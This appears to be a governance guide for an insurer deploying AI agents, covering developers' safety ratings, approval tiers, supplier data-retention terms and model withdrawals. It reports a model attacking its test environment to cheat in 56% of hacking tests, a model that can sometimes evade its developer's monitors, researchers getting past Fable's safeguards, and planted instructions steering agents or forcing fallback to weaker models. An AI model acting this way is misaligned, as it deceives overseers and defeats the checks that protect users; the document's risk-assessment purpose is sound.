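Many other models have no rating. The models that DeepSeek and Alibaba published through 2025, which were among the most widely used, came without a rating on any scale like those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A missing rating means only that the developer has not published a judgement, but it is easy to mistake for a low rating, especially in a spreadsheet where an empty cell sits beside one marked "High".

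Outside testers can fill part of the gap. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. For the insurer's claims agent, which reads emails from strangers, this finding is more useful than a rating for biological weapons. But it comes from a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival, and it applies only to the versions the centre tested.

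Even a good safety rating for an open-weight model covers less than a rating for a hosted one. Much of the protection that Anthropic and OpenAI describe consists of filters and monitoring that run on their own servers, and a downloaded model doesn't include these. If the insurer runs an open-weight model itself, it has to provide any filters.

### Why the levels cannot be converted into one another

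Developers' safety labels describe different things, so most entries in a chart that matched them to each other, for example ASL-3 to High, would be wrong.

| Scheme | What the label describes | Dangers it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASLs | The protections around a model now | Mainly misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and theft of the model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | The model's ability in one category | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | OpenAI |
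| Google's Critical Capability Levels | The model's ability in one category, with an earlier alert | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Google |
| The EU's systemic-risk category | A legal status, presumed from training computing | Large-scale harm of any kind in the EU | The developer notifies; the Commission can designate |

Cybersecurity is the clearest example. Astra is classified as Critical in this area, but Claude models have no equivalent classification because none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks. Anthropic tests and restricts its models' hacking abilities outside this scheme. An insurer comparing a model labelled "Critical" with one labelled "ASL-3" could not tell from the labels which was more capable of hacking.

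The schemes are most alike in biology, where Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold and OpenAI's High level both concern helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Even there, OpenAI's label describes the model, while Anthropic's describes the safeguards, which Anthropic may have applied only because it couldn't rule the danger out.

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the thresholds differ. Anthropic's requires the pace of progress to double. OpenAI's Critical level, in the April 2025 framework, requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. One of Google's levels requires progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, but doesn't give a number. A threefold speedup due to AI would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's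 Critical threshold, and whether it met Google's would depend on how Google's staff interpreted "substantially".

Developers also use similar words to rate different things. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic publication separate from its system cards, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as "low". The February report had rated it "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's rating estimates the danger that remains after protections, whereas OpenAI's "High" is a level of ability before any protections. If the insurer's inventory had a single "risk level" column, it would list Anthropic as low and OpenAI as high, even though the two ratings are not comparable.

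### Dangerous ability and poor behaviour

The earlier distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do applies to all of these labels. OpenAI defines Critical entirely by what the model can do. Astra has the higher rating, but OpenAI's tests suggest that it behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. One test gave models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also reports that Astra is much harder to trick with prompt injection, which is probably the most relevant fact in the document for the claims agent.

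OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working it produces before an answer, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. The model with the higher rating behaved better on most tests, but it is less certain that monitors would catch its bad conduct, and the "Critical" rating doesn't indicate either of these differences.

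The label does predict more interruptions in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the extra checks on Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When a check interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if an organisation's own software is calling the model, the task stops. Processing of an insurance claim could stop halfway because the model is rated for a danger unrelated to claims.

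### How far can a user organisation rely on the labels?

The main argument for relying on developers' classifications is that user organisations can't realistically replace them. The insurer can test a model on 300 old claims, but it can't find out whether the model can break into a hardened operating system or help a novice to grow a pathogen. Developers can, and their classifications have had consequences for them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build better filters for weapons-related content. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to avoid a rating that brings delay and restrictions, so when it assigns one anyway, the rating deserves some belief. It also has a weaker reason to exaggerate, since a "Critical" rating advertises a powerful product. Because the incentive to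 avoid a high rating is stronger, a developer's statement that its model falls below a threshold deserves more scrutiny than a statement that it is above.

Outside reviewers have supported some of the developers' conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold for automated research by then, although the company had not declared that it had.

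That disagreement shows how much judgement goes into applying even a numerical definition. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a model's "effective scale" (computing combined with efficiency) grows 9-fold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double pace. Anthropic must compare the pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it had sustained without such help.

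*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a chatbot, traces what happened next through the original documents. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. In early November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applied Anthropic's definition to METR's newer findings and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

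On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the filing concerned the company's overall progress and the card concerned one model. But a customer who read only the system card, as most would, could have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold.

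Companies make all these judgements about themselves. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 report. Anthropic had based its judgement of the models' abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In notes on its policy page that month, it admitted that showing a model had not reached its earlier threshold for automated research required more subjective assessments than it would like. In 2024 it had disclosed that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, a fault that tends to make a model look safer than it is.

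Outside review is less useful than it could be because the developer controls what reviewers can publish. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Having METR's word as well as Anthropic's is better than having Anthropic's alone, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

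A label can also be formally correct while a protection it implies is switched off. According to The Next Web's account of the August Risk Report, Anthropic over eleven months ran 133 million conversations between contractors and its models without the filters for biological weapons. These filters are a central part of the ASL-3 protections. Nobody could have discovered the lapse from the label. It affected contractors' conversations, so it is not evidence that customers' traffic went unfiltered.

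The definitions also change, and ASLs have had three meanings in three years. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the people ASL-3 security must stop, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. It revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in April and July. The company gave reasons each time, and some are good. For example, readers had confused a doubling of AI progress with a doubling of researchers' productivity, and the April change clarified that Anthropic meant AI progress.

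The most criticised change was to the commitment behind the levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 contains no such unconditional promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. A personal post defending the new version, *responsible scaling policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Even if that defence is right, a user organisation cannot safely base a five-year plan on a policy the developer may always revise, unless the same promise is also in a contract.

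The insurer can protect itself from much of this by keeping a careful record. An entry should include the policy version and the system card's date, as in "under ASL-3 protections, policy version 3.4, system card of 9 November 2026", so that a later reader can look up what the words meant. "ASL-3" alone will be nearly useless in two years. For OpenAI and Google models, the entry should name the category as well as the level, and state whether the developer found that the model had reached that level or only treated it as if it had. For a model without a rating, "none published" is better than an empty cell.

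The record will matter more for some deployments than others. If an attacker took over the coding agent, a model with Critical hacking ability could do more harm than a weaker one, to the extent that the developer's safeguards failed. The claims agent can't run commands, and its most likely mistakes, such as paying the wrong person, are far too small for any of these schemes to cover, so a model below every threshold could still make them.

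## How does a classification become a decision to approve a use?

A developer's rating of a model doesn't by itself determine how risky a particular use is. Suppose the insurer's press office wants to use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity, to summarise competitors' public announcements, while a regional office wants to use a small, unrated open-weight model to send refunds to customers. A bad summary would do little harm, but the small model could repeatedly send money to the wrong people. If the insurer relied only on the developers' ratings, it would hold up the summaries for a security review and let the refunds through.

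The insurer could instead ignore the model and look only at the use. This is a much better rule, because the same model can be harmless in one deployment and harmful in another. But it assumes that an agent's permissions will restrict it whichever model it runs on. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat in OpenAI's hacking tests give some reason to doubt this. A claims agent has less reason to attack the systems around it than a model asked to hack. Still, if the insurer gave its coding agent a model that could exploit unknown flaws, the description of the use would stay the same even though the agent might be able to access more.

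### Asking about the model and the use separately

An approval tier should therefore depend on both what the model can do and what the deployment exposes to it. For exposure, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists factors the insurer could use. They include access to sensitive data, the power to change records as well as read them, and whether anyone can undo an action. The insurer might define three levels:

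- Low exposure: the model only drafts or summarises, and an employee reads the result before anyone relies on it. It sees private data only if an employee pastes it in, under a contract that covers such data.
- Medium exposure: the model can open private records itself, or make changes that the insurer can easily undo.
- High exposure: the model can do something that is hard to undo, such as paying money, writing to customers or running commands on a computer connected to live systems, or it helps to decide how the insurer treats a person.

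Evidence about the model comes from the developer's rating, outside evaluations and the insurer's own tests. A High rating in cybersecurity matters to an insurer because it bears on whether the model could get round technical limits, while one in biology hardly matters. The insurer's own tests can show whether the model does the task reliably and resists planted instructions. A weak model may be less likely to get round a limit but more likely to make mistakes, such as paying the wrong person.

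| Evidence about the model | Low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested: it passed the insurer's tests for this task, and testers looked for strong hacking ability and found none | Low tier. Enter it in the inventory and start | Medium tier. The owner approves, and an employee checks a sample of the work | High tier. The owner and the security team both approve, software outside the model enforces the limits, and the agent starts with a few cases |
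| Unknown: the rating or the tests are missing | Low tier. Enter it and start, on an approved platform | Refuse until it passes the insurer's own tests, then Medium tier | Refuse until the insurer's tests and an outside evaluation fill the gap |
| Powerful: it has a High or Critical rating for hacking, or got round technical limits in a test | Low tier. Enter it and start, with no tools connected | High tier. As above, with connections only to the systems the task needs | High tier. As above, and only after security testers have tried and failed to get the agent past its limits |

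The press office can use Astra immediately, because the model's ability makes almost no difference in the first column, but the regional office has to wait for tests. Many of the strongest models, including OpenAI's, now belong in the bottom row. A weaker model that passes the tests may be easier to approve for an exposed deployment.

One bad answer should be enough to move a deployment into a higher column. Some organisations add up scores instead, but the University of California warns in its guide to assessing AI risks that a total can obscure a significant risk. The formula in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for rating agents, has this flaw. It multiplies impact (up to 10) by autonomy (up to 5), takes 60% of the result, and adds 40% of a score for tool access (up to 20). An agent with the maximum scores for autonomy and tool access but only 2 for impact gets 0.6 × (2 × 5) +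 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the lowest tier because the middle one starts at 15.2. If somebody has underestimated the impact, high scores for autonomy and tool access can't make up for the mistake.

Loose wording can cause similar trouble. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* defines each of its Low, Moderate and High risk tiers as systems with "any of the following" features. Taken literally, this puts an agent that handles only low-risk data but can delete it permanently in both the Low and High tiers. A system should have to meet every condition on the list to be classified as low risk, but only one to be classified as high risk.

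### The insurer's three deployments

Suppose Model A's developer tested its hacking ability and found it well below the upper levels. Model A then belongs in the top row for any task on which it has passed the insurer's own tests.

The drafting assistant is rated Low because it has no tools, and an employee corrects each letter and decides whether to send it. This tier is correct only if employees really do this. Kaganovich and Chuvakin (2026) point out in *Risk Tiering AI Use Case* that a system is effectively autonomous if its reviewer lacks the time or competence to review it. If each employee had to send 200 letters a day, the assistant would in effect be writing to customers by itself, and the insurer should treat its exposure as high.

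The coding agent is currently rated High because it runs commands on a programmer's computer and can use any passwords and connections it finds there. The insurer could bring it down to Medium by moving it to an isolated machine with a copy of the code and having a programmer check each change before it goes live. The programmers would get quicker approval in return for the safer design. IMDA describes a similar choice at Bank of Singapore, where agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth but cannot start work on their own or make decisions.

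If the programmers later replaced Model A with a model like Astra, the coding agent would go back up to High. Its use and exposure would be the same, but the isolation might not contain a model that can find unknown flaws.

The claims agent is in the High tier for several reasons, any one of which would be enough. It pays money, writes to customers and opens their files, all after reading emails from strangers. The 500-euro limit doesn't lower the tier, because it applies to each payment and 200 wrong payments could cost 100,000 euros. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for agents' tools, likewise rates creating one support ticket as low-risk but creating 50 in a batch as medium-risk.

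Some advisers would refuse the claims agent altogether. BCG's example of a prohibited use is an agent that can start transactions without human approval, runs on a newly adopted model and uses external data. *The Integrator Advantage* is more permissive. It rules out "autonomous high-value payments" as a starting point, but accepts agents that handle narrowly defined standard cases and pass every deviation to a person. The claims agent roughly fits that description, since it may not handle injury claims or refuse cover. It has also passed the tests recorded in its inventory entry.

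Approval is defensible if the agent starts small. It could spend the first few weeks preparing payments for an employee to confirm, then pay a small share of claims on its own. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing based on interviews with executives, describes how One New Zealand, a telecoms company with more than fifty agents, introduces them to small groups first. The company's leaders also set one absolute rule for customer service, which is never to give a customer a wrong price. It would help the insurer to write down a similar rule before the agent pays anyone.

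### Unrated, fine-tuned and routed models

A model without a published classification starts in the "unknown" row. The University of California sensibly tells users to count it as a risk when they lack the information to assess something or the supplier declines to disclose it. An unrated model may still be less dangerous than Astra. The insurer can fill part of the gap with its own tests and part with outside evaluations, such as the US government's tests of DeepSeek models. The insurer's own tests would show whether a model pays claims correctly but are unlikely to reveal hacking ability, so under the table an unrated model needs both before it gets payment rights.

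Fine-tuning means training a model further on an organisation's own examples. If the insurer fine-tuned Model A on 10,000 old letters, the developer's rating would describe the model before that training. The training may have weakened the model's refusals or its resistance to planted instructions. A high rating should still apply to the new model, because the ability is probably still there, but a low rating should lapse until the insurer has repeated its tests. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* requires a system to be classified again after fine-tuning, a switch to a different underlying model, or a rewrite of its instructions that affects its abilities or autonomy.

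Some products send requests to several models, to save money or because a safeguard has blocked the first choice. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) describes a June 2026 example in which the product could pass a request to another Claude model when the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were triggered. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the analyst objects that an average can hide a heavy effect on particular kinds of work. A customer who doesn't know which model answered also can't tell whether a poor answer came from the chosen model, its replacement or a safeguard.

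The insurer should give such a product the strictest tier that any of its models would need for that use. Stanford University applies the same rule to agents that call other agents, so the whole chain gets the controls for its highest category. If a supplier won't say which models it uses, the product belongs in the "unknown" row. A fallback model needs its own tests for each task it takes over, so Model B should not make payments just because it has passed the tests for letters.

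### Refuse by default, or permit by default?

Default refusal means that nobody may start a deployment until a reviewer approves it, while default permission lets a team start at once if the deployment meets the conditions of its tier. Several organisations use both, and differ mainly in which deployments need a reviewer's approval.

Stanford University sets quite a high threshold for review. Its framework, which is advisory, lets people deploy Low and Moderate systems once they have completed a checklist. High-risk systems need a data risk assessment by the privacy and security offices, as do any systems from outside suppliers that the university hasn't approved. The framework also distinguishes between agents that serve one person, a department or the public, but this doesn't change who must review them. The owner of a Moderate customer service chatbot can therefore release it to the public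 without anyone else's approval, although the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and the owner must monitor it. The insurer's table is stricter, because anything that writes to customers counts as high exposure.

The State of Oregon's *AI Risk Management Framework* is for agencies that want to use AI in low-risk ways, and it tells those with higher-risk plans to consult the state's central IT office.

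According to IMDA, MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by how much they can do alone. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, those at the middle levels through an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels through a review of their technical design. By default, an agent that comes with a supplier's software may act only within that supplier's own products, because the supplier may not have tested it elsewhere. The insurer could easily adopt this rule, which would also cover AI features that a supplier switches on without notice.

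Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, applies different defaults within a single agent. It scored each type of internal IT request on the harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample.
- About 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, need an engineer's approval before the agent acts.
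- About 10%, such as security changes, are closed to the agent.

Dayos says replacing its old ticketing system with the agent saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. However, it classes password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but the impostor may already have copied files.

Refusing uses by default causes delays, and slow reviews push people towards using tools they haven't declared. BCG suggests reducing the delay by asking how new a use is as well as how risky. For example, a customer service chatbot that moves to a second product line can reuse the protections from the first, so a reviewer needs to check only what has changed. BCG thinks this should take days. It expects up to 20% of requests to be like this and 5% to 15% to need a full review.

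Under default permission, a wrongly classified deployment can do harm until someone notices. Default permission is therefore a good choice for the Low tier, where an employee reads every result, but a poor one for payments. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the consequences, since these accounts don't compare how often each default has led to harm.

### When people set tiers too low

A team that wants to deploy its agent quickly has an incentive to choose answers that place it in the Low tier. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes the same incentive for companies under the EU's AI Act, where a lower category brings fewer duties.

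The best evidence on how organisations respond to this incentive comes from the US government. OMB requires minimum risk practices for any use that an agency labels high-impact. In the 2025 inventories, the Department of Health and Human Services gave that label to two of its nearly 450 uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The Justice Department gave it to 36% of its uses, and Veterans Affairs to 59%. The four uses that the health department had flagged a year earlier no longer had a label. One of them extracts details about the parents of separated children from border officials' notices. The department reasoned that the tool only extracts data and is not a principal basis for decisions, but a wrong detail could still mislead the official who decides.

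Figures for the whole government look better. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those flagged in 2024 had kept a high-impact label. Agencies had downgraded 32 and upgraded 8. Some downgrades may only reflect a change in the definition, which Brookings says narrowed from AI that significantly influences an outcome to AI that is its principal basis. But FedScoop reported that some agencies removed the label around the April 2026 deadline for high-impact uses to comply with the rules or stop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. For the same reason, the insurer's form should ask questions with checkable answers, such as whether the agent can send a payment.

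*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that a team can also split a system into parts that each look harmless. For example, the team could split the claims agent into one agent that only recommends payments and another that only pays what the first recommends. Stanford's rule for chains of agents would catch this if the inventory records which agents call each other.

Other systems are put in the wrong tier by honest mistake. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large company used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the AI Act. The researchers watched 11 of them classify real projects and logged how the other 67 used the tool on their own. Participants had trouble with the legal definitions and with working out what the Act covers, but clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably. Examples are easy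 to add, and the insurer could start with its own three deployments. The study also suggests caution about punishment. Stanford University can discipline people who certify a system inaccurately, which may deter lying, but an employee who fears a penalty for an honest error may prefer not to register the system at all.

Canadian government departments assess their automated decision systems with the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The score sets the system's impact level. From level 2 upwards, experts must review the assessment, and the department must publish the review or a plain summary before the system goes live, under the rules in the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The reviewers' form in GCcollab's *Complete the review checklist* includes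 a question on whether any discrepancies point to a different level from the one recorded. Level 1 systems don't require this review, so it can't catch a system that a department has wrongly scored at level 1.

The insurer needs to check some Low entries as well to catch that kind of error. It can also let a team raise its own deployment's tier but not lower it. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) proposes this for software that assigns tiers to agents' tasks. Under its proposal, the tier rises automatically if an agent on a light task selects a tool that changes data, and the agent cannot certify that its own risk has fallen.

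Checking Low entries need not take long. Each quarter, someone from the security team could pick ten at random and classify them again without seeing the original answers. If one in five Low entries were wrong, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If only one in twenty were wrong, that chance would fall to about 40%. A sample with no errors would therefore be better evidence against a widespread problem than against a rare one.

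## What conditions do suppliers attach, and what happens when access ends?

After approving a deployment, the insurer still depends on the supplier. The developer decides who may use its model, which requests the model will answer and how long to keep the text, and it can change these terms or withdraw the model. For the most capable models, the terms now depend partly on how much harm the developer thinks the model could do if misused. A model's skill at hacking can therefore determine whether a supplier stores the emails of the insurer's customers, even though that skill has nothing to do with insurance claims.

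### Covered Models and data retention

Anthropic attaches extra conditions to its Covered Models. Its help page, *Covered Models*, defines these as Claude models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and whose abilities create elevated risk if misused. In late November 2026 the page listed six: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (added on 9 June), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (31 August), and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November). Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, isn't on the list. The list matters more to customers than the AI Safety Levels because it changes the terms of service.

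The main condition is that prompts and answers must be stored for at least 30 days. Many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the supplier discards the text after processing it. By default, they can't have this anywhere Covered Models are available, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) points out that the rule overrides existing agreements. Other Claude models keep their old terms, but the retention setting applies to a whole workspace (a separate area within a customer's account) or, on Microsoft's cloud, to a whole subscription. If the insurer wanted Fable for its coding agent and zero retention for its claims agent, it would have to run them in separate workspaces or subscriptions.

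Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. By default nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation that an automated system has flagged, and a log records each time they do. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the text stays in that company's cloud. These protections are reasonable, but they don't help a firm that has promised its clients that no supplier will keep their data.

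Customers objected, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* calls the rule an "unforced error", especially as OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero retention. In early September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan them for misuse, but send any warning to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic charges nothing for this, although the cloud provider charges for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer also has to find people to deal with the alerts.

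Several large companies praise the scheme in Anthropic's announcement, but some of them helped to design it and none had used it in normal service. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. The product page for the November model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, still lists the scheme as unavailable. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their "own internal business applications", though Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement. The claims agent writes to the public, so the insurer would need to ask whether it counts as internal.

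### Fable, Mythos and the model that answers instead

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the current versions. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer of these protections. Reports about Mythos's hacking ability therefore also apply to Fable, though Fable's safeguards are meant to stop customers from using that ability.

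When one of Fable's filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, blocks a request, a less capable Claude model may answer instead. At the June launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. The arrangement in version 5.2 is more complicated, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains:

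- Requests for offensive hacking techniques, such as building malware, go to Opus 4.8.
- Many requests in biology and chemistry go to Opus 5, as do a few kinds of request about developing large language models.
- Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model.

Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically and show a notice naming the model that answered. Customers at first couldn't see when the safeguards on language-model development were active, but Anthropic made them visible after a backlash, according to Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

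When an organisation's own software calls the model, the switch happens only if a programmer has set it up. Otherwise, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success on the web, along with the reason the model stopped. If the insurer's claims agent ran on Fable and its software checked only for error codes, it could treat a blocked claim as finished. The software also has to check why the model stopped.

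The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A householder's email about a chemical spill might trigger a block even if the insurer's instructions were harmless. An attacker could also add such text to move the claims agent to a weaker model that is easier to trick. The insurer would therefore have to test both Opus models on claims before it allowed the switch. Sending blocked claims to an employee would be simpler if there were few of them.

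### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI also offers versions of its models with looser safeguards to customers it has checked. It began the programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added tiers, which give customers who pass stricter checks access to more powerful abilities. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, for specialised work with the customer's authorisation.

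Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with that of Anthropic, which was then giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. The two companies' approaches are now more alike, as security teams can apply to Anthropic for advanced hacking abilities on several models, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

The insurer's security testers might need vetted access, though the claims agent does not. The testers have to attack the coding agent's limits before the insurer can approve a powerful model for that agent, and an ordinary model could refuse to help. If the testers obtained vetted access, the insurer should record it as a separate deployment, with its own credentials and a short list of users, to keep the less restricted model away from the coding agent.

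### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June (11:21 pm in Frankfurt), it received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

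The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and concluded that the method exposed none of Fable's exceptional abilities. Customers could do little to judge who was right, because the government had not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the legal basis was probably a 2018 law that lets the department impose licence requirements by private letter, and calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

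On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned from 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and then on the other companies' clouds. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding. A customer that had tested Fable before the withdrawal would have needed to repeat at least its coding tests.

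Customers lost the models for about two and a half weeks. The harm was probably modest, because few organisations would have moved important work to a model within three days of its release, and those that had could go back to an older one. A similar order against a model that had been in service for a year would be much more disruptive. Customers who used an alias for the newest model were more exposed than most, because the alias could have switched them to Fable on the Tuesday and left them without a working model when access ended on the Friday.

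In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to find every route by which their software could reach the two models, including aliases, fallback settings and suppliers' products, and to record when access stopped and what replaced it. The firm warned that a substitute may need its own review, because customer contracts, data restrictions or sector rules may not allow it.

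*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, advises companies to plan for losing a model at 48 hours' notice or less. Most AI contracts let the supplier suspend service to comply with regulations, so customers should find out what remedy, if any, they would have. The firm also expects regulators to ask banks and other regulated businesses about their dependence on a single foreign supplier.

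### Planned retirements

Developers also routinely retire old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic emails customers using the model through its own service, but tells those on a cloud platform to check which dates apply to them. Other hosts can give less notice. DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days, though it may adjust this to match Anthropic's or OpenAI's schedule.

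The insurer reviews its claims agent about every three months, so a sixty-day retirement notice could arrive and run out between two reviews. The notice should therefore go straight to the agent's owner and trigger a review. The insurer also needs to watch for retirements that affect software it has bought. Make, whose product links other programs into automatic workflows, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Any customer that had replaced Opus 4 with Fable 5 that week would have lost Fable 5 on 12 June and Opus 4 on 15 June.

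### Chinese open-weight models and the House report

No supplier can switch off an open-weight model that the insurer has downloaded, so such a model is an attractive fallback. Many of the best ones are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of these Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that the models are already widely used but hard to track, and that companies choose them for their price, their performance and the freedom to customise them. The chairs also say that no American open-weight model yet competes at that price and performance.

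IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The article also reports that DoorDash, a delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so searching their supplier invoices would not have revealed these models.

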